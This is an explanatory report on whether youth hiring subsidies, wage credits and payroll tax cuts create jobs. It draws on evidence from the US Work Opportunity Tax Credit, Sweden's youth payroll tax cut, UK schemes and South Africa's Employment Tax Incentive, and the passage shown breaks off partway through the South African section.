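# Do youth hiring subsidies and wage credits work, and could they cushion AI displacement?

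## What are youth hiring subsidies, and how are they supposed to work?

A youth hiring subsidy is a cash payment or tax relief that a government gives an employer for taking on a young worker, usually for a limited time. Economists call it a wage credit when it is given through the tax system as a share of the worker's pay. Hiring subsidies are a type of active labour market policy, as are training and help with job search. These programmes are meant to move people into work, not only to support their incomes.

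The UK, where around a million young people are not in education, employment or training (NEET), runs several of these schemes at once. In the UK Parliament's *Business: Young People* (2026), a written answer from November, the minister Andrew Western listed three payments that the government expects to support up to 200,000 "employment opportunities". An opportunity here means a place that the government pays for. Employers might have created many of those places anyway, so the total is a poor guide to how many extra jobs the payments create.

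### Four kinds of instrument

Tax credits for hiring from a target group refund part of a new worker's wages. The best-known one, the US Work Opportunity Tax Credit, was created by Congress in 1996 and covers up to 40% of first-year pay for hires from ten groups, as Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver describe in *Hiring Subsidies for the Disadvantaged*. Other subsidies are cash grants, which employers don't have to claim through a tax return. According to the UK government's guidance, *Youth Jobs Grant*, an employer receives £1,800 from the sixth week and £1,200 after 18 weeks for hiring someone aged 18 to 24 who has been out of work for at least six months and is on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

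Age-based payroll tax cuts are, strictly speaking, wage subsidies rather than hiring subsidies, because they depend on the worker's age and don't require a new hire. British employers pay National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, at 15% of each worker's pay above £5,000 a year, but they owe nothing for most workers under 21. On a salary of £20,000, the relief is worth £2,250 a year. Firms get it for every eligible worker, including those they already employ, which makes it easy to run but expensive.

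With fully paid temporary jobs, the government covers the whole wage. The British Jobs Guarantee, a successor to the pandemic-era Kickstart scheme, pays for 25 hours a week at the minimum wage for six months. It also pays up to £2,650 to the organisation that places and supports the young person. Cominetti, Diniz and colleagues (2026) put the maximum cost at just over £11,300 per participant in *Take a chance on me*, a briefing for the Resolution Foundation think tank. In *90,000 young people furthest from work to be given guaranteed job*, the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) promised such a job to every eligible claimant aged 18 to 24 in Great Britain from the end of November.

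Apprenticeship funding pays for a job that comes with formal training. Governments can offer a grant, such as the £2,000 that smaller British employers now receive for taking on an apprentice under 25, or impose a levy. Since 2017 British employers with a pay bill of £3 million or more have paid 0.5% of it into a fund that they can draw on only to train apprentices. Germany's dual system, in which trainees split their time between a firm and a vocational school, is the usual point of comparison.

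### Why subsidise young workers in particular?

New workers usually produce less than experienced ones, and a minimum wage limits how far their pay can fall to match. Suppose an 18-year-old's work is worth £9 an hour to a café, and the legal minimum is £10, as it was for British 18-to-20-year-olds in 2025-26. The café loses £1 an hour until the worker improves, and may well hire someone older instead. A subsidy of £1 an hour covers the loss until then.

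This gap may not explain much youth unemployment. The UK raised the minimum wage for 18-to-20-year-olds from 72% of the adult rate in 2023 to 85% in 2026. Cominetti and colleagues estimate that employers would have hired 15,000 more workers aged 16 to 20 in 2025-26 if the youth rates had kept their 2023 ratios to the adult rate. The share of young people not in education, employment or training (NEET) would have been 13.3% instead of 13.5%. In their model, employment falls by 0.2% for each 1% rise in labour costs, half the response that the UK's official forecaster uses. Doubling their estimate would give 30,000 more workers, which is still small compared with the million young people who are NEET.

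Employers also know very little about somebody who has never had a job. Alan Milburn, who leads a government review of the subject, reports in *Young people and work* (2026) that six in ten young people not in employment, education or training (NEETs) have never worked, up from four in ten in 2005, and that employers see older, experienced candidates as safer hires. A subsidy lets a firm take on a young person at a lower cost, see how they work, and then decide whether to keep them at full cost. A. J. G. Brown calls this the screening effect in *Can hiring subsidies benefit the unemployed?*, an evidence review for the labour economics institute IZA, and reports that Swedish and Swiss employers do use subsidised hires in this way.

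Another argument for subsidies is that firms train young workers too little. Much of what a first job teaches (turning up on time, dealing with customers, using ordinary software) is useful to any employer. The firm that does the teaching pays for supervision and slow early work, and a rival can hire the worker away a year later. In standard economic theory, young workers can pay for such training themselves by accepting low starting wages, but minimum wages and low savings limit how far they can do that. If the argument holds, a subsidy pays firms for a benefit that other employers collect. The argument is stronger for apprenticeships than for jobs that teach almost nothing, but a flat payment per hire treats the two alike.

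Finally, being out of work early in a career may do lasting damage to employment and pay, which economists call scarring. Skills fade or never form, and employers may take a long gap as a bad sign. A review of hiring experiments by D'hert of Ghent University found that up to six months out of work helped candidates because they could start at once. The harm became noticeable after about twelve months, mainly because employers expected them to be less productive.

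*Off to a bad start* (Filomena, Giorgetti and Picchio, 2025) followed 10,295 Italians who left education with a secondary school diploma, some of them for 25 years, and measured the share of their first three years that they spent out of work. Spending ten percentage points more of that time out of work, or about three and a half months, lowered yearly earnings five years after school by 2.6% for men and 3% for women. After 25 years, the loss had shrunk to 0.9% for men and 0.7% for women. These estimates imply that a full year out of work would lower earnings at the five-year mark by roughly 9% to 10%. The effect on time spent in work had disappeared by the tenth year, so the remaining loss came from lower pay.

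People who struggle to find a first job also differ from those who don't in ways such as motivation or family circumstances. Comparing the two groups without adjusting for this attributes the effects of those differences to scarring from early unemployment. When Filomena and colleagues left such hidden differences out of their model, the estimated loss for men at five years was more than three times as large. This is a reason for caution about Milburn's figure of up to £300,000 in lost lifetime earnings. That figure is also for a much more excluded group, 24-year-olds who have never had a job.

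Scarring is worse for some young people than for others. In *Graduates in a Cycle*, Pavlova (2026) found that among American graduates who had started college in good times, each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation cut initial earnings by 1.7%, and the loss faded within three years. Among those who had started in a downturn, the initial loss was 2.8%, and it lasted more than a decade. Pavlova's explanation is that a lack of jobs draws weaker and poorer students into college, and that high unemployment at graduation hurts these students most. If so, scarring is a much stronger argument for subsidizing young people with poor prospects than for subsidizing the young in general.

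### Who gains from the money?

An employer that receives a £3,000 hiring subsidy may end up less than £3,000 better off, because wages can rise in response. *Wage Subsidies*, a video lesson from the online economics course Marginal Revolution University, uses the example of a $4 subsidy and a market wage of $10.50 an hour. The subsidy makes workers cheaper, so firms try to hire more of them and bid up pay. Pay stops rising once the number of people who want jobs at the new wage equals the number firms want to hire at that wage minus $4.

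How the $4 divides depends on elasticities. An elasticity here is the percentage change in the number of workers, wanted or available, when the wage changes by 1%. For a small subsidy the rule is:

worker's share = demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

If the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 1.5, workers get a quarter of the subsidy. Pay rises by $1 to $11.50, the firm's cost falls by $3 to $7.50, and employment grows by about 14%.

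In this model, a subsidy can have the same effect whether it goes to the employer or the worker. Dickert-Conlin and Holtz-Eakin (1999), in *Employee-Based Versus Employer-Based Subsidies to Low-Wage Workers*, show that a credit to employers worth a share c of wages has the same effect as a credit to workers worth c/(1 − c), so a 40% credit for the firm matches a 67% top-up for the worker. They still modestly favour paying workers. The model assumes that firms know who qualifies and claim the credit, but in practice few did.

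The result changes if $10.50 is a legal minimum, set above the wage at which everyone who wants a job would find one. Unemployed people are already willing to work for $10.50, so a firm that needs more staff has no reason to offer more. Pay stays the same, the firm's costs fall by the full $4, and employment grows by about 19% instead of 14%. This is why economists expect subsidies for low-paid young workers to affect jobs more than pay, at least while there are still unemployed people willing to work at the minimum wage. In a review for IZA, Brown cites French hiring subsidies that left wages unchanged, and puts this down to the high minimum wage and wide coverage of collective agreements.

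Customers gain when firms pass some of the saving on as lower prices. Competition should lead cafés to do this if every café in town receives the same tax relief for all its young staff. A single café with one subsidised hire has little reason to cut its prices, and if it would have made that hire anyway, it keeps the subsidy as profit.

### From subsidised hires to additional jobs

Evaluators call that last case deadweight, meaning the share of subsidised hires that would have happened without the subsidy. Some writers call it windfall. It is nearly the opposite of "deadweight loss" in tax theory, which arises because a subsidy changes behaviour. In the example without a minimum wage, the last person hired needs $11.50 to make working worthwhile but produces only $7.50 of value for the firm, and society loses the difference. A scheme in which every hire would have happened anyway has 100%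 deadweight but, leaving aside the taxes that fund it, no deadweight loss.

Other hires happen only because of the subsidy, but they take a job from someone else. Substitution occurs when a firm hires a subsidised worker instead of an unsubsidised one, such as a 20-year-old who brings a grant instead of a 27-year-old who does not. Crowding out is the loss of jobs for other job seekers or at other firms, as when a subsidised café undercuts the one across the road, which then lets a waiter go. Authors use these terms quite differently. Cominetti and colleagues, for example, count a subsidised worker who fills an existing vacancy as deadweight, even if someone else would otherwise have filled it.

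Employers can also game a subsidy by churning, which means replacing workers when their subsidy ends to claim a new one. Each replacement counts as another subsidised hire, though the number of jobs stays the same. Requiring employers to keep workers for some time after the subsidy ends discourages this, but it adds paperwork and means fewer employers use the subsidy.

If only people with poor prospects qualify for a subsidy, it can stigmatize them, because employers can infer those prospects from an applicant's eligibility. Dickert-Conlin and Holtz-Eakin point to several American experiments in which eligible job seekers did substantially worse when they had to identify themselves to employers. Narrow targeting reduces deadweight, because few people in the target group would have found work unaided, but it also increases the stigma.

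What an extra job costs follows from the shares of hires that added nothing:

cost per additional job = subsidy per hire / (1 − deadweight − substitution − crowding out)

An additional job is one that exists only because of the subsidy. A hypothetical scheme that pays £3,000 for each of 100 hires spends £300,000. If 80 of those hires would have happened anyway (known as deadweight) and another ten replace other workers, only ten jobs are additional. Each costs £30,000, ten times the payment per hire. The result is very sensitive to these estimates. If deadweight is 85%, only five jobs are additional and each costs £60,000.

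The shares must all refer to the same total. A study might exclude deadweight first and then report that half of the remaining hires replaced other workers. In the invented scheme, that is half of 20, or 10% of all hires. Subtracting 50% instead would give a negative number of jobs. Job length also affects comparisons between studies. Cominetti and colleagues double the cost of a six-month job to get the cost of a year's work, which makes their figures look worse than those of a study that counts every job equally, regardless of length.

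A hiring subsidy can do a lot for the young people who take part without creating any jobs. Imagine that 100 long-term unemployed young people enter subsidised jobs, all of them vacancies that firms would have filled anyway. A year after the subsidy ends, 50 are in work, compared with 35 of 100 similar people who did not take part. The participant effect, which is the change in a subsidised person's later employment or earnings compared with similar people, is 15 percentage points, a good result. But the firms employ no more people than they would have without the scheme, and 100 other applicants missed out on those vacancies. If some of those applicants are in the comparison group, the true gain is less than 15 points, because the scheme lowered that group's employment. Brown argues in the IZA review that a subsidy with hardly any net effect on employment can still be desirable if it reduces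 long-term unemployment. Whether it does depends on how quickly the people who missed out find other work, which may take a long time in a weak labour market.

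## Do tax credits and cash payments for hiring from target groups change whom firms hire?

The best evidence comes from the US Work Opportunity Tax Credit (WOTC), until recently the largest hiring subsidy in the federal budget. In 2022 states approved about 2.5 million claims, equal to roughly 4% of all new US hires, and the credit cost the government more than $2 billion a year. Jain and colleagues found that employers would have made almost all of those hires anyway.

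### How the American credit worked

For most eligible workers, the credit was 40% of the first $6,000 of pay, up to $2,400, if they worked at least 400 hours. The employer got 25% if they worked 120 to 399 hours, and nothing if they worked fewer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025* (2026), the credit applied to only the first $3,000 of pay for young people in summer jobs, but to as much as $24,000 for some veterans.

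Being young was not usually enough to qualify. About two-thirds of subsidised hires were people aged 18 to 39 whose families had received food stamps (now SNAP, which helps poor households buy food) for at least three of the previous five months. Other groups included families on cash welfare, people with a recent felony conviction and people who had been unemployed for 27 weeks. In Wisconsin, the average subsidised worker was 28.

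To stop employers from claiming the credit for people they had already chosen, Congress required the employer and the worker to sign a form, under penalty of perjury, confirming that the worker had given the eligibility information by the day of the job offer. The employer then had 28 days after hiring to send the claim to a state agency.

Firms could not count on getting the full 40%. In three states with good records, half of the approvals took more than 119 days, and many claims failed. A third of the workers with approved claims left before working 120 hours, so their employers received nothing. Jain and colleagues calculate that across all hires for which firms applied, the credit covered about 19% of the first $6,000 of pay.

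The Work Opportunity Tax Credit lapsed on 31 December 2025 and had not returned by 30 October 2026. On that date, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and more than 470 other business organisations asked Congress to restore it until the end of 2030, raise the rate to 50% and link the ceilings to inflation (*U.S. Chamber, Others Urge Congress to Extend the Work Opportunity Tax Credit*, 2026). A month later, Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) did not include a tax package among the main bills that Congress hoped to pass before the session ended. In the meantime, states can prepare certificates but can't issue them. Making the credit permanent could cost $19 billion over ten years, according to *The Work Opportunity Tax Credit Does Not Work to Increase Opportunity* (2025) by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that opposes renewal.

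The coalition wants the new credit to cover hires made since 1 January 2026. Congress has often backdated renewals, and the coalition argues in its letter that employers kept hiring from the target groups because they expected another backdated renewal. A backdated credit can only have influenced employers who were counting on it. For other employers it would be deadweight, since they made their hires without it.

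### What happened to hiring in Wisconsin

The latest version of the Wisconsin research is *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver (2026). They linked two decades of earnings records to data on benefits and criminal convictions, covering 13 million people, and to more than 800,000 employer applications for the credit.

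Food stamp recipients are a useful group for testing the tax credit because its rules treat very similar people differently. Until 2007, only recipients aged 18 to 24 qualified. Congress then raised the upper limit to 39. Employers have little other reason to treat someone aged 24 years and 11 months differently from someone who has just turned 25, so a sudden drop in hiring at 25 before 2007, or at 40 afterwards, would be a sign that the credit was working.

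The researchers tested for such a drop at both ages. They also compared the change in hiring of people who became eligible in 2007 with the change for people a few years older or younger, whose eligibility stayed the same. Finally, they looked at what happened after June 2017, when Wisconsin let employers file claims electronically. This made claiming much easier, and approved claims rose from about 8,000 to 12,000 a quarter.

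The table shows how much each of these changed the share of food stamp recipients who started a new job in a given quarter. That share was between 10% and 20%, depending on age. Margins of error are for 95% confidence.

| Test | Rise in subsidised hiring (percentage points) | Change in all hiring (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits, 25 and 40 combined | 0.97 | 0.07 (± 0.20) |
| Age limit of 25 only, before 2007 | 0.60 | 0.08 (± 0.47) |
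| 2007 extension, both age groups | 1.15 | −0.10 (± 0.43) |
| 2007 extension, ages 25 to 27 only | 1.42 | 0.00 (± 0.61) |
| Electronic filing, 2017 | 0.38 | 0.32 (± 0.45) |

Employers claimed the money but hired almost no additional people from the eligible group. Combining the tests, Jain and colleagues estimate that the credit raised hiring by 0.07 percentage points, and they rule out an effect above about 0.2. Workers did not gain through higher pay or longer jobs either, since the credit raised their earnings by no more than $20 a quarter.

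The researchers estimated deadweight, the share of subsidised hires that would have happened anyway, by dividing the rise in all hiring by the rise in subsidised hiring and subtracting the result from one. If eligibility raises people's chance of getting a subsidised job by one percentage point, but their chance of getting any job by only 0.25 points, deadweight is 75%. The average across their tests implies 97% deadweight, and they can't rule out 100%.

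The credit's age limit of 25 allows a direct test of whether it helped young workers. Before 2007, food stamp recipients were about as likely to find a new job just after they turned 25 as just before. But the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect on hiring could be as high as 0.55 points, almost as large as the 0.6-point rise in subsidised hiring. This test alone therefore can't show that most of the credits went to hires that would have happened anyway. The 2007 extension provides firmer evidence for people aged 25 to 27. Their subsidised hiring rose by 1.4 points, but their total hiring did not rise. Even at the edge of the margin of error, more than half of the extra subsidised hires would have happened anyway. The 97% figure relies mostly on people close to 40, for whom there are many more records.

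The test based on electronic filing is the weakest. Its estimate suggests that most of the extra subsidised hires would not have happened without the subsidy, but the margin of error is so large that the result is also consistent with no effect.

The researchers also compared firms before and after their first claim for the credit. Once a firm started claiming, its approved claims for food stamp recipients aged 35 to 39 rose by 0.31 a year relative to claims for those aged 40 to 44. Its hiring of the younger group rose by only 0.03 a year relative to the older group, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This test would have detected firms that took a few years to adapt their recruitment, but the researchers found none. Firms in industries that stood to gain most from the 2007 extension did not expand their workforces or payrolls any faster than others.

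There was no sign that firms replaced subsidized workers to collect new credits. Departures did not rise once workers had earned $6,000, after which firms could claim no more credit for them. Firms also did not keep workers just long enough to earn a higher rate, even though reaching 400 hours raised the credit by $540 at a typical wage of $9 an hour. Recruiting and training a replacement may cost more than the credit is worth, and the replacement might not be eligible.

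Half of Wisconsin's approved claims between 2005 and 2019 went to 48 firms, which accounted for only 9% of hires. About half of the 50 largest users were temporary staffing agencies, and most of the rest were large listed companies or fast-food franchise operators. Employers like these hire enough low-paid workers that many will be eligible by chance, and they can afford to pay a contractor to handle the forms.

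### Why firms ignored the money

A firm can't favour eligible applicants if its hiring manager doesn't know who is eligible. Jain and colleagues randomly sampled 170 Wisconsin firms that used the credit, then applied for jobs at those that were advertising. Only 18% of the application forms asked anything that would reveal eligibility. In nearly half of those cases, the questions were on the website of an outside contractor, which does not usually pass the answers to the hiring manager. The researchers estimate that managers knew which applicants were eligible at no more than 10% of the firms.

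The requirement to sign the form by the day of the job offer did little to prevent this. It ensures that the firm has the information before it makes the offer, but not that the manager has it before choosing whom to hire. A firm can pick a candidate, have them fill in the form, then make the offer and file a valid claim.

Jain and colleagues also ran an online survey of people who hired staff for firms that used the credit but did not ask applicants about eligibility before hiring them. When asked why they didn't, 68% cited fear of discrimination lawsuits. The food stamp rule gives employers a reason to prefer people under 40, which could look like age discrimination. In 2020, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law issued a formal opinion that employers could rely on in court, but this seems to have changed little. In the survey, 38% said they did not want to scare off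 applicants, who may worry that admitting to being on benefits will count against them.

The researchers considered two other explanations. One is that firms need a fixed number of workers of a particular kind, whatever they cost. But when an eligible worker left, firms were about as likely to hire someone just over the age limit as someone just under it, so employers seem to treat the two groups as interchangeable. The other is that employers saw eligibility as a bad sign, which cancelled out the value of the credit. The researchers reject this because some firms should then have hired more eligible workers when claims became cheaper after 2017, but the electronic filing test behind this argument is too imprecise to settle the matter. A more convincing objection is that most managers didn't know who was eligible, so they couldn't have held it against them.

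A subsidy that covers nearly every low-paid hire avoids this problem because employers don't need to ask applicants about benefits. A French credit of that type raised employment during the 2008-09 recession.

### The case for the credit

Some researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. Hamersma (2005), in *The Effects of an Employer Subsidy on Employment Outcomes*, also used Wisconsin records, but studied people on cash welfare between 1999 and 2001. Families became eligible once they had received welfare for at least nine of the previous 18 months, so Hamersma compared people who had just reached nine months with similar people who had left welfare after six to eight. With the longest-term recipients excluded, eligibility raised employment by 5.6 percentage points in the second quarter, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth. Workers whose employers claimed the credit earned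 about 10% more, which means firms passed on roughly 40% of its value, but this gain did not last beyond the subsidised job.

There are several possible reasons why Hamersma found a short-run effect and Jain and colleagues did not. The groups differed, and some of the welfare recipients also qualified for a second credit, worth up to $8,500 over two years. Hamersma's sample was much smaller, at about 3,500 people. The comparison is also less clean, because people who leave welfare after seven months may differ in unrecorded ways from those who stay on it. The size of the effect is hard to explain too. Employers claimed a credit at some point for only about 10% of the people in Hamersma's data, so an increase of 5.6 points in a single quarter would mean a very large share of the claims were for additional jobs. When the longest-term recipients are included, the estimate is only 2.1 points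 and not statistically significant.

The credit may have worked better for disabled veterans. In 2012, Paul Heaton of the RAND Corporation estimated that extending the credit to many more of them in 2007 had raised their employment by about two percentage points. That would fit the explanation that employers respond only when they know who is eligible. Applicants often put military service on their CVs, and employers can say openly that they want to hire veterans, which they are unlikely to do for people on food stamps. The maximum credit was also larger. But we can learn little from this about young people with no work history, who have nothing comparable to put on a CV.

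Peter Cappelli, a management professor whom supporters of the credit often cite, argues in *Assessing the Effect of the Work Opportunity Tax Credit* (2011) that employers who use it adjust their hiring towards the target groups, so it is not a windfall for them. He agrees with Jain and colleagues that employers don't churn workers, but the Wisconsin evidence contradicts him on windfalls, even for the heaviest users of the credit. The 50 firms with the most approved claims were no more likely to hire eligible people than ineligible ones. Hamersma notes that 16 employers interviewed by the US Department of Labor in 2001 liked the credit but reported very few changes in how they recruited or whom they hired. Jain and colleagues also found no effect on the benefits that eligible people received or on their criminal convictions, contrary to lobbyists' claims that the credit pays for itself by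 taking people off benefits and out of crime.

### Earlier American experiments

Deadweight was already a problem under WOTC's predecessor, the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit, which ran from 1979 to 1994. The credit originally covered half of first-year pay up to $6,000 and a quarter of second-year pay. It was largely a youth subsidy, since about 86% of those eligible were under 25. At first, employers could claim it for workers they had hired some time before.

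Bishop and Montgomery (1993), in *Does the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit Create Jobs at Subsidized Firms?*, surveyed more than 3,400 employers and found that firms that made more use of the credit grew faster, by about three jobs for every ten subsidised hires. This estimate is too high because growing firms have more vacancies, and so more chances to claim the credit. Measuring subsidised hires as a share of all hires biases the estimate downward, and gave 1.3 jobs for every ten. The true figure is probably between the two, so at least 70% of the credits paid for jobs that would have existed anyway.

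Firms could still have used the credit to give existing jobs to different people. Bishop and Montgomery tested this and found that the share of workers under 25 rose slightly when firms hired people they knew to be eligible. In a firm with 100 workers, ten such hires led to about 2.4 more jobs for young people. Most of these jobs came from the firm growing, not from young workers replacing older ones. The gain may be smaller across the economy, because the survey could not detect jobs lost at competing firms.

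The finding that young workers gained a little is more encouraging than the Wisconsin results. The difference may be partly because Bishop and Montgomery counted only hires whose eligibility the employer knew about in time for it to affect the decision. But they had to rely on a survey and compare firms that chose to use the credit with firms that did not, whereas Jain and colleagues could compare people whose eligibility depended only on their age. The Wisconsin evidence is therefore stronger, although its results are less precise for people under 25 than for older workers.

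Telling employers who is eligible can also backfire. In an experiment in Dayton, Ohio, in 1980 and 1981, the organisers gave some disadvantaged job seekers a voucher that promised a subsidy to any employer who hired them, while others looked for work without one. The economist Gary Burtless analysed the results in 1985 and found that people with vouchers were significantly less likely to find a job. This was probably because the voucher showed employers that they were on welfare, which carried a stigma.

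Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of harm than a comparison between people who chose to use a subsidy and people who did not. But it was a single experiment in one city during a weak labour market, and employers may have reacted differently to an unfamiliar voucher than they would to an established scheme. It suggests caution about one of the reforms Jain and colleagues propose, certifying people as eligible before they apply for jobs. Early certification would give managers the information they currently lack, but would also show them which applicants are on benefits.

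### Cash payments under the UK Youth Contract

The UK's Youth Contract, which ran from 2012 to 2015, offered employers cash payments of up to £2,275 if they hired someone aged 18 to 24 who had been claiming unemployment benefits and kept them for six months. The Youth Jobs Grant now works much the same way.

The government's evaluation put deadweight at 76%, based on asking employers that had received the payment what they would have done without it. Asking employers is much cheaper than linking millions of earnings records, and it captures their own account of the decision. However, people often can't say reliably what they would have done in different circumstances. An employer who wants the payments to continue also has a reason to exaggerate their influence, while one who is proud of choosing staff on merit has a reason to play it down.

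The 76% is therefore not directly comparable with the 97% from Wisconsin, which did not rely on employers' guesses about what would have happened. The 76% also does not account for substitution, so fewer than 24% of the hires may have been additional jobs.

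## Do payroll tax cuts and wage vouchers for young workers create jobs?

Sweden's payroll tax cut raised young workers' employment, whereas the American tax credit barely did. Each extra job was expensive because employers also got the lower rate for young workers they already employed. The evidence is more mixed from South Africa and Jordan, where employers had to claim the subsidy.

### Sweden's tax cut

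Swedish employers normally pay a flat payroll tax of about 31.4% on all wages. In July 2007, a new centre-right government cut the rate to 21.3% for workers turning 19 to 25 that year. In January 2009, it cut the rate to 15.5% and extended it to everyone turning 26 or younger. Together, the cuts lowered the cost of employing a young worker paid 100 kronor from 131.42 to 115.49 kronor, or by 12.1%. The government lost revenue worth about 0.8% of GDP a year.

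Eligibility depended only on year of birth, so *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) could compare people young enough to qualify with people slightly too old, before and after the reform. The paper uses records of the whole Swedish population.

Even five or six years after the reform, there was no jump in pay at the age limit, so employers kept the whole saving on each young worker. In the simplest economic model, employers would instead bid up the pay of a 26-year-old over that of an equally good 27-year-old until both cost the same to employ. A minimum wage could explain the lack of a jump, but pay didn't respond among the best-paid fifth of workers either. Saez and colleagues suspect that firms, perhaps under pressure from unions, avoid paying colleagues different wages for similar work.

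Employers kept more young workers on once they became cheaper. The share of the labour force in work rose by 2.1 percentage points among people aged 20 to 26, relative to people aged 27 to 35. This measure leaves out people who are neither working nor registered as unemployed. As a share of the whole population of that age, the gain was 1.4 points, with a wider margin of error. About 80% of the increase came from young people staying in jobs longer, and the rest from unemployed people finding work sooner.

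Firms with many young staff gained most from the tax cut. Saez and colleagues compared firms that had spent about 32% of their pay bill on young workers in 2006 with firms that had spent about 13%. Relative to 2006, employment grew 4.6% more in the first group than in the second, and profits grew 8% more. Growth was strongest in firms that probably had trouble borrowing, which suggests that the extra cash helped as well as the lower cost of labour. The firms with more young staff also shared the money with workers who were too old to qualify, whose pay rose 2.6% more than that of similar workers in the comparison firms. Young workers' pay may therefore have risen too, but comparing 26- and 27-year-olds cannot show a raise that both groups received.

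### Was it worth the money?

Egebark and Kaunitz (2013), in *Do payroll tax cuts raise youth employment?*, studied the same reform and concluded that it was an inefficient way to create jobs. They estimated that it raised the employment of eligible workers by 2.7% in 2007 and 1.4% in 2008, and that the larger cut in 2009 added nothing. Each extra job cost between 1.0 and 1.6 million kronor ($150,000 to $240,000), more than four times as much as hiring someone directly at the average wage.

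Egebark and Kaunitz found that a 1% fall in labour costs raised youth employment by about 0.3% in the early years, and Saez and colleagues found a similar effect of about 0.2%. The cost per job is high because the response is small and the relief covers everyone. At 0.2%, a 12.1% saving in labour costs raises employment by about 2.5%, so the government subsidises 100 jobs that would have existed anyway for every two or three it adds. Nearly 98% of the subsidised jobs would therefore have existed without the tax cut. The proportion is about the same for the American tax credit, although the Swedish effect is statistically significant and applied to a whole age group.

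Egebark and Kaunitz also found no effect on some of the young people with the poorest prospects, namely those born abroad and those registered as unemployed. The effect was much larger for people with up to two years of vocational training after secondary school, whose employment rose by 7% in 2008. A possible reason is that the least skilled cost employers more than they produced, even with the tax cut.

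In *Payroll Taxes and Youth Labor Demand*, a later version of their work, Egebark and Kaunitz (2014) reported that employment rose four to five times as much for workers aged 21 and 22 as for 25-year-olds. They also found that the response to lower labour costs was close to zero in the deep recession of 2009. They concluded that governments need to target payroll tax cuts narrowly and time them carefully.

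### Jobs that outlasted the subsidy

A centre-left government elected in 2014 judged that the tax cut created too few jobs for its cost and withdrew it in steps between May 2015 and June 2016. This raised employers' costs for young workers by about 14%. If the lower cost alone had kept the extra young people in work, their employment should have fallen back.

Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) found in *Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies* that the gain in youth employment had not disappeared by 2018, after the subsidy had ended. Hysteresis is an effect that continues after its cause has gone. The table shows the estimated gain in the employment rate, in percentage points, relative to people aged 35 to 40.

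| Years | Status of the tax cut | Ages 20–26 | Ages 20–26, adjusted for the business cycle | Ages 27–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–13 | In force | 2.3 | About 2.5 | Not significant |
| 2014–15 | In force, then partly withdrawn | 4.4 | 3 to 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 2016–18 | Withdrawn | 6.3 | Just over 3 | 2.5 |

The last column covers people who had qualified for the lower rate but had since become too old for it. Their employment began to rise only in 2014, by which time most had spent several years in subsidised work. This suggests that early experience helped them later.

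Young people's employment rises and falls more sharply with the economy than older people's, and Sweden was recovering from a recession in these years. Saez and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating the extra sensitivity with data from 1993 to 2006 and removing its effect. The adjusted figures are more believable because the adjusted gain levels off after the repeal, whereas the unadjusted gain keeps growing, and it is hard to see why removing a subsidy would strengthen its effect. The adjustment assumes, however, that young people's sensitivity to the economy did not change after 2006.

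Saez and colleagues estimate that the tax cut cost $113,943 for each extra year of work in 2010-13. Their estimate falls to $58,766 when they include the tax cut's final years, the years after its repeal and the gains among older workers. Both figures ignore the extra tax that the new workers paid, and the lower one depends on the unadjusted estimates. For workers aged 20 to 26 alone, the equivalent cost is about $65,000, or roughly $88,000 if the gain was a steady three points a year.

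It is less clear why employment stayed high after the repeal. One possibility is that employers who had hired more young people found they were better workers than expected. The researchers searched 4.9 million job ads for phrases that excluded the young, such as a minimum age. The share of ads with such phrases fell during the reform and did not recover afterwards. But it fell by only about 0.4 percentage points, and a broad law against discrimination that Sweden introduced in 2009 may also have contributed. Employers may also have been slow to respond to the repeal. The effects on people who had aged out took about seven years to appear, so three years after the repeal may be too soon to see all the losses.

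*Payroll Taxes and Youth Labor Demand* (Egebark and Kaunitz, 2018) found little sign of lasting gains once workers became too old to qualify. Its data ended in 2011, and Saez and colleagues also found no significant gain for people aged 27 and 28 before 2014, so the two results are compatible. They are discouraging for governments that want a quick effect, because a tax cut that lasts two or three years may end before any lasting benefit begins. Sweden's next attempt, a smaller cut for workers aged 23 and under, ran only from January 2021 to March 2023.

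### Why automatic relief reaches employers

Swedish employers did not have to apply for the lower rate. They entered the wages of staff in each birth cohort into the government's payroll software, which displayed the tax rate and calculated the bill. As a result, almost every eligible employer got the relief every month. Managers could also take the lower rate into account when hiring, since Swedish CVs usually include the applicant's age. The American credit depended on applicants' benefit records, which few hiring managers saw. Asking for someone's age also carries less stigma than asking whether they are on food stamps, though it is legally risky in some countries.

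In January 2007, Sweden also introduced New Start Jobs, a hiring subsidy that employers had to apply for. It initially refunded the equivalent of the whole payroll tax for people who had been out of work for at least a year, or six months if they were under 25. It saved employers much more per worker than the youth tax cut, but in its first two years they applied for it for only about 0.5% of people aged 19 to 26, according to Egebark and Kaunitz. Few young people had been out of work long enough to qualify, so the low number does not prove that paperwork put employers off. It does show that even a generous subsidy can do little for a whole age group when few people in it qualify.

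A payroll tax cut for everyone under 27 is simple, but it also subsidizes workers the firm already employs, and most young workers are not new hires. The British relief for workers under 21 has the same drawback. Limiting the tax cut to new hires would cost much less, but employers would have to prove when each worker started, and they would have a reason to replace staff when the relief ran out. It would also do less to help young people keep their jobs, which is where most of Sweden's gain came from.

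### South Africa's Employment Tax Incentive

Since January 2014, employers in South Africa have been able to claim a tax credit for up to two years for newly hired, low-paid workers aged 18 to 29. Under the original rules, the monthly credit in the first year was half of pay for workers earning up to 2,000 rand a month and a flat 1,000 rand for those earning between 2,000 and 4,000 rand. Above that it shrank, reaching zero at 6,000 rand. The credit halved in the second year. For a worker earning 3,000 rand a month, the employer got back a third of the wage in the first year and a sixth in the second. The scheme is due to run until February 2029.

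More than 40% of South Africans under 30 in the labour force were unemployed, but many firms did not claim the subsidy. Ebrahim and Pirttilä (2022) found in *A policy for the jobless youth in South Africa* that employers claimed it for 30% of eligible workers in the 2015 tax year and 49% by 2018.

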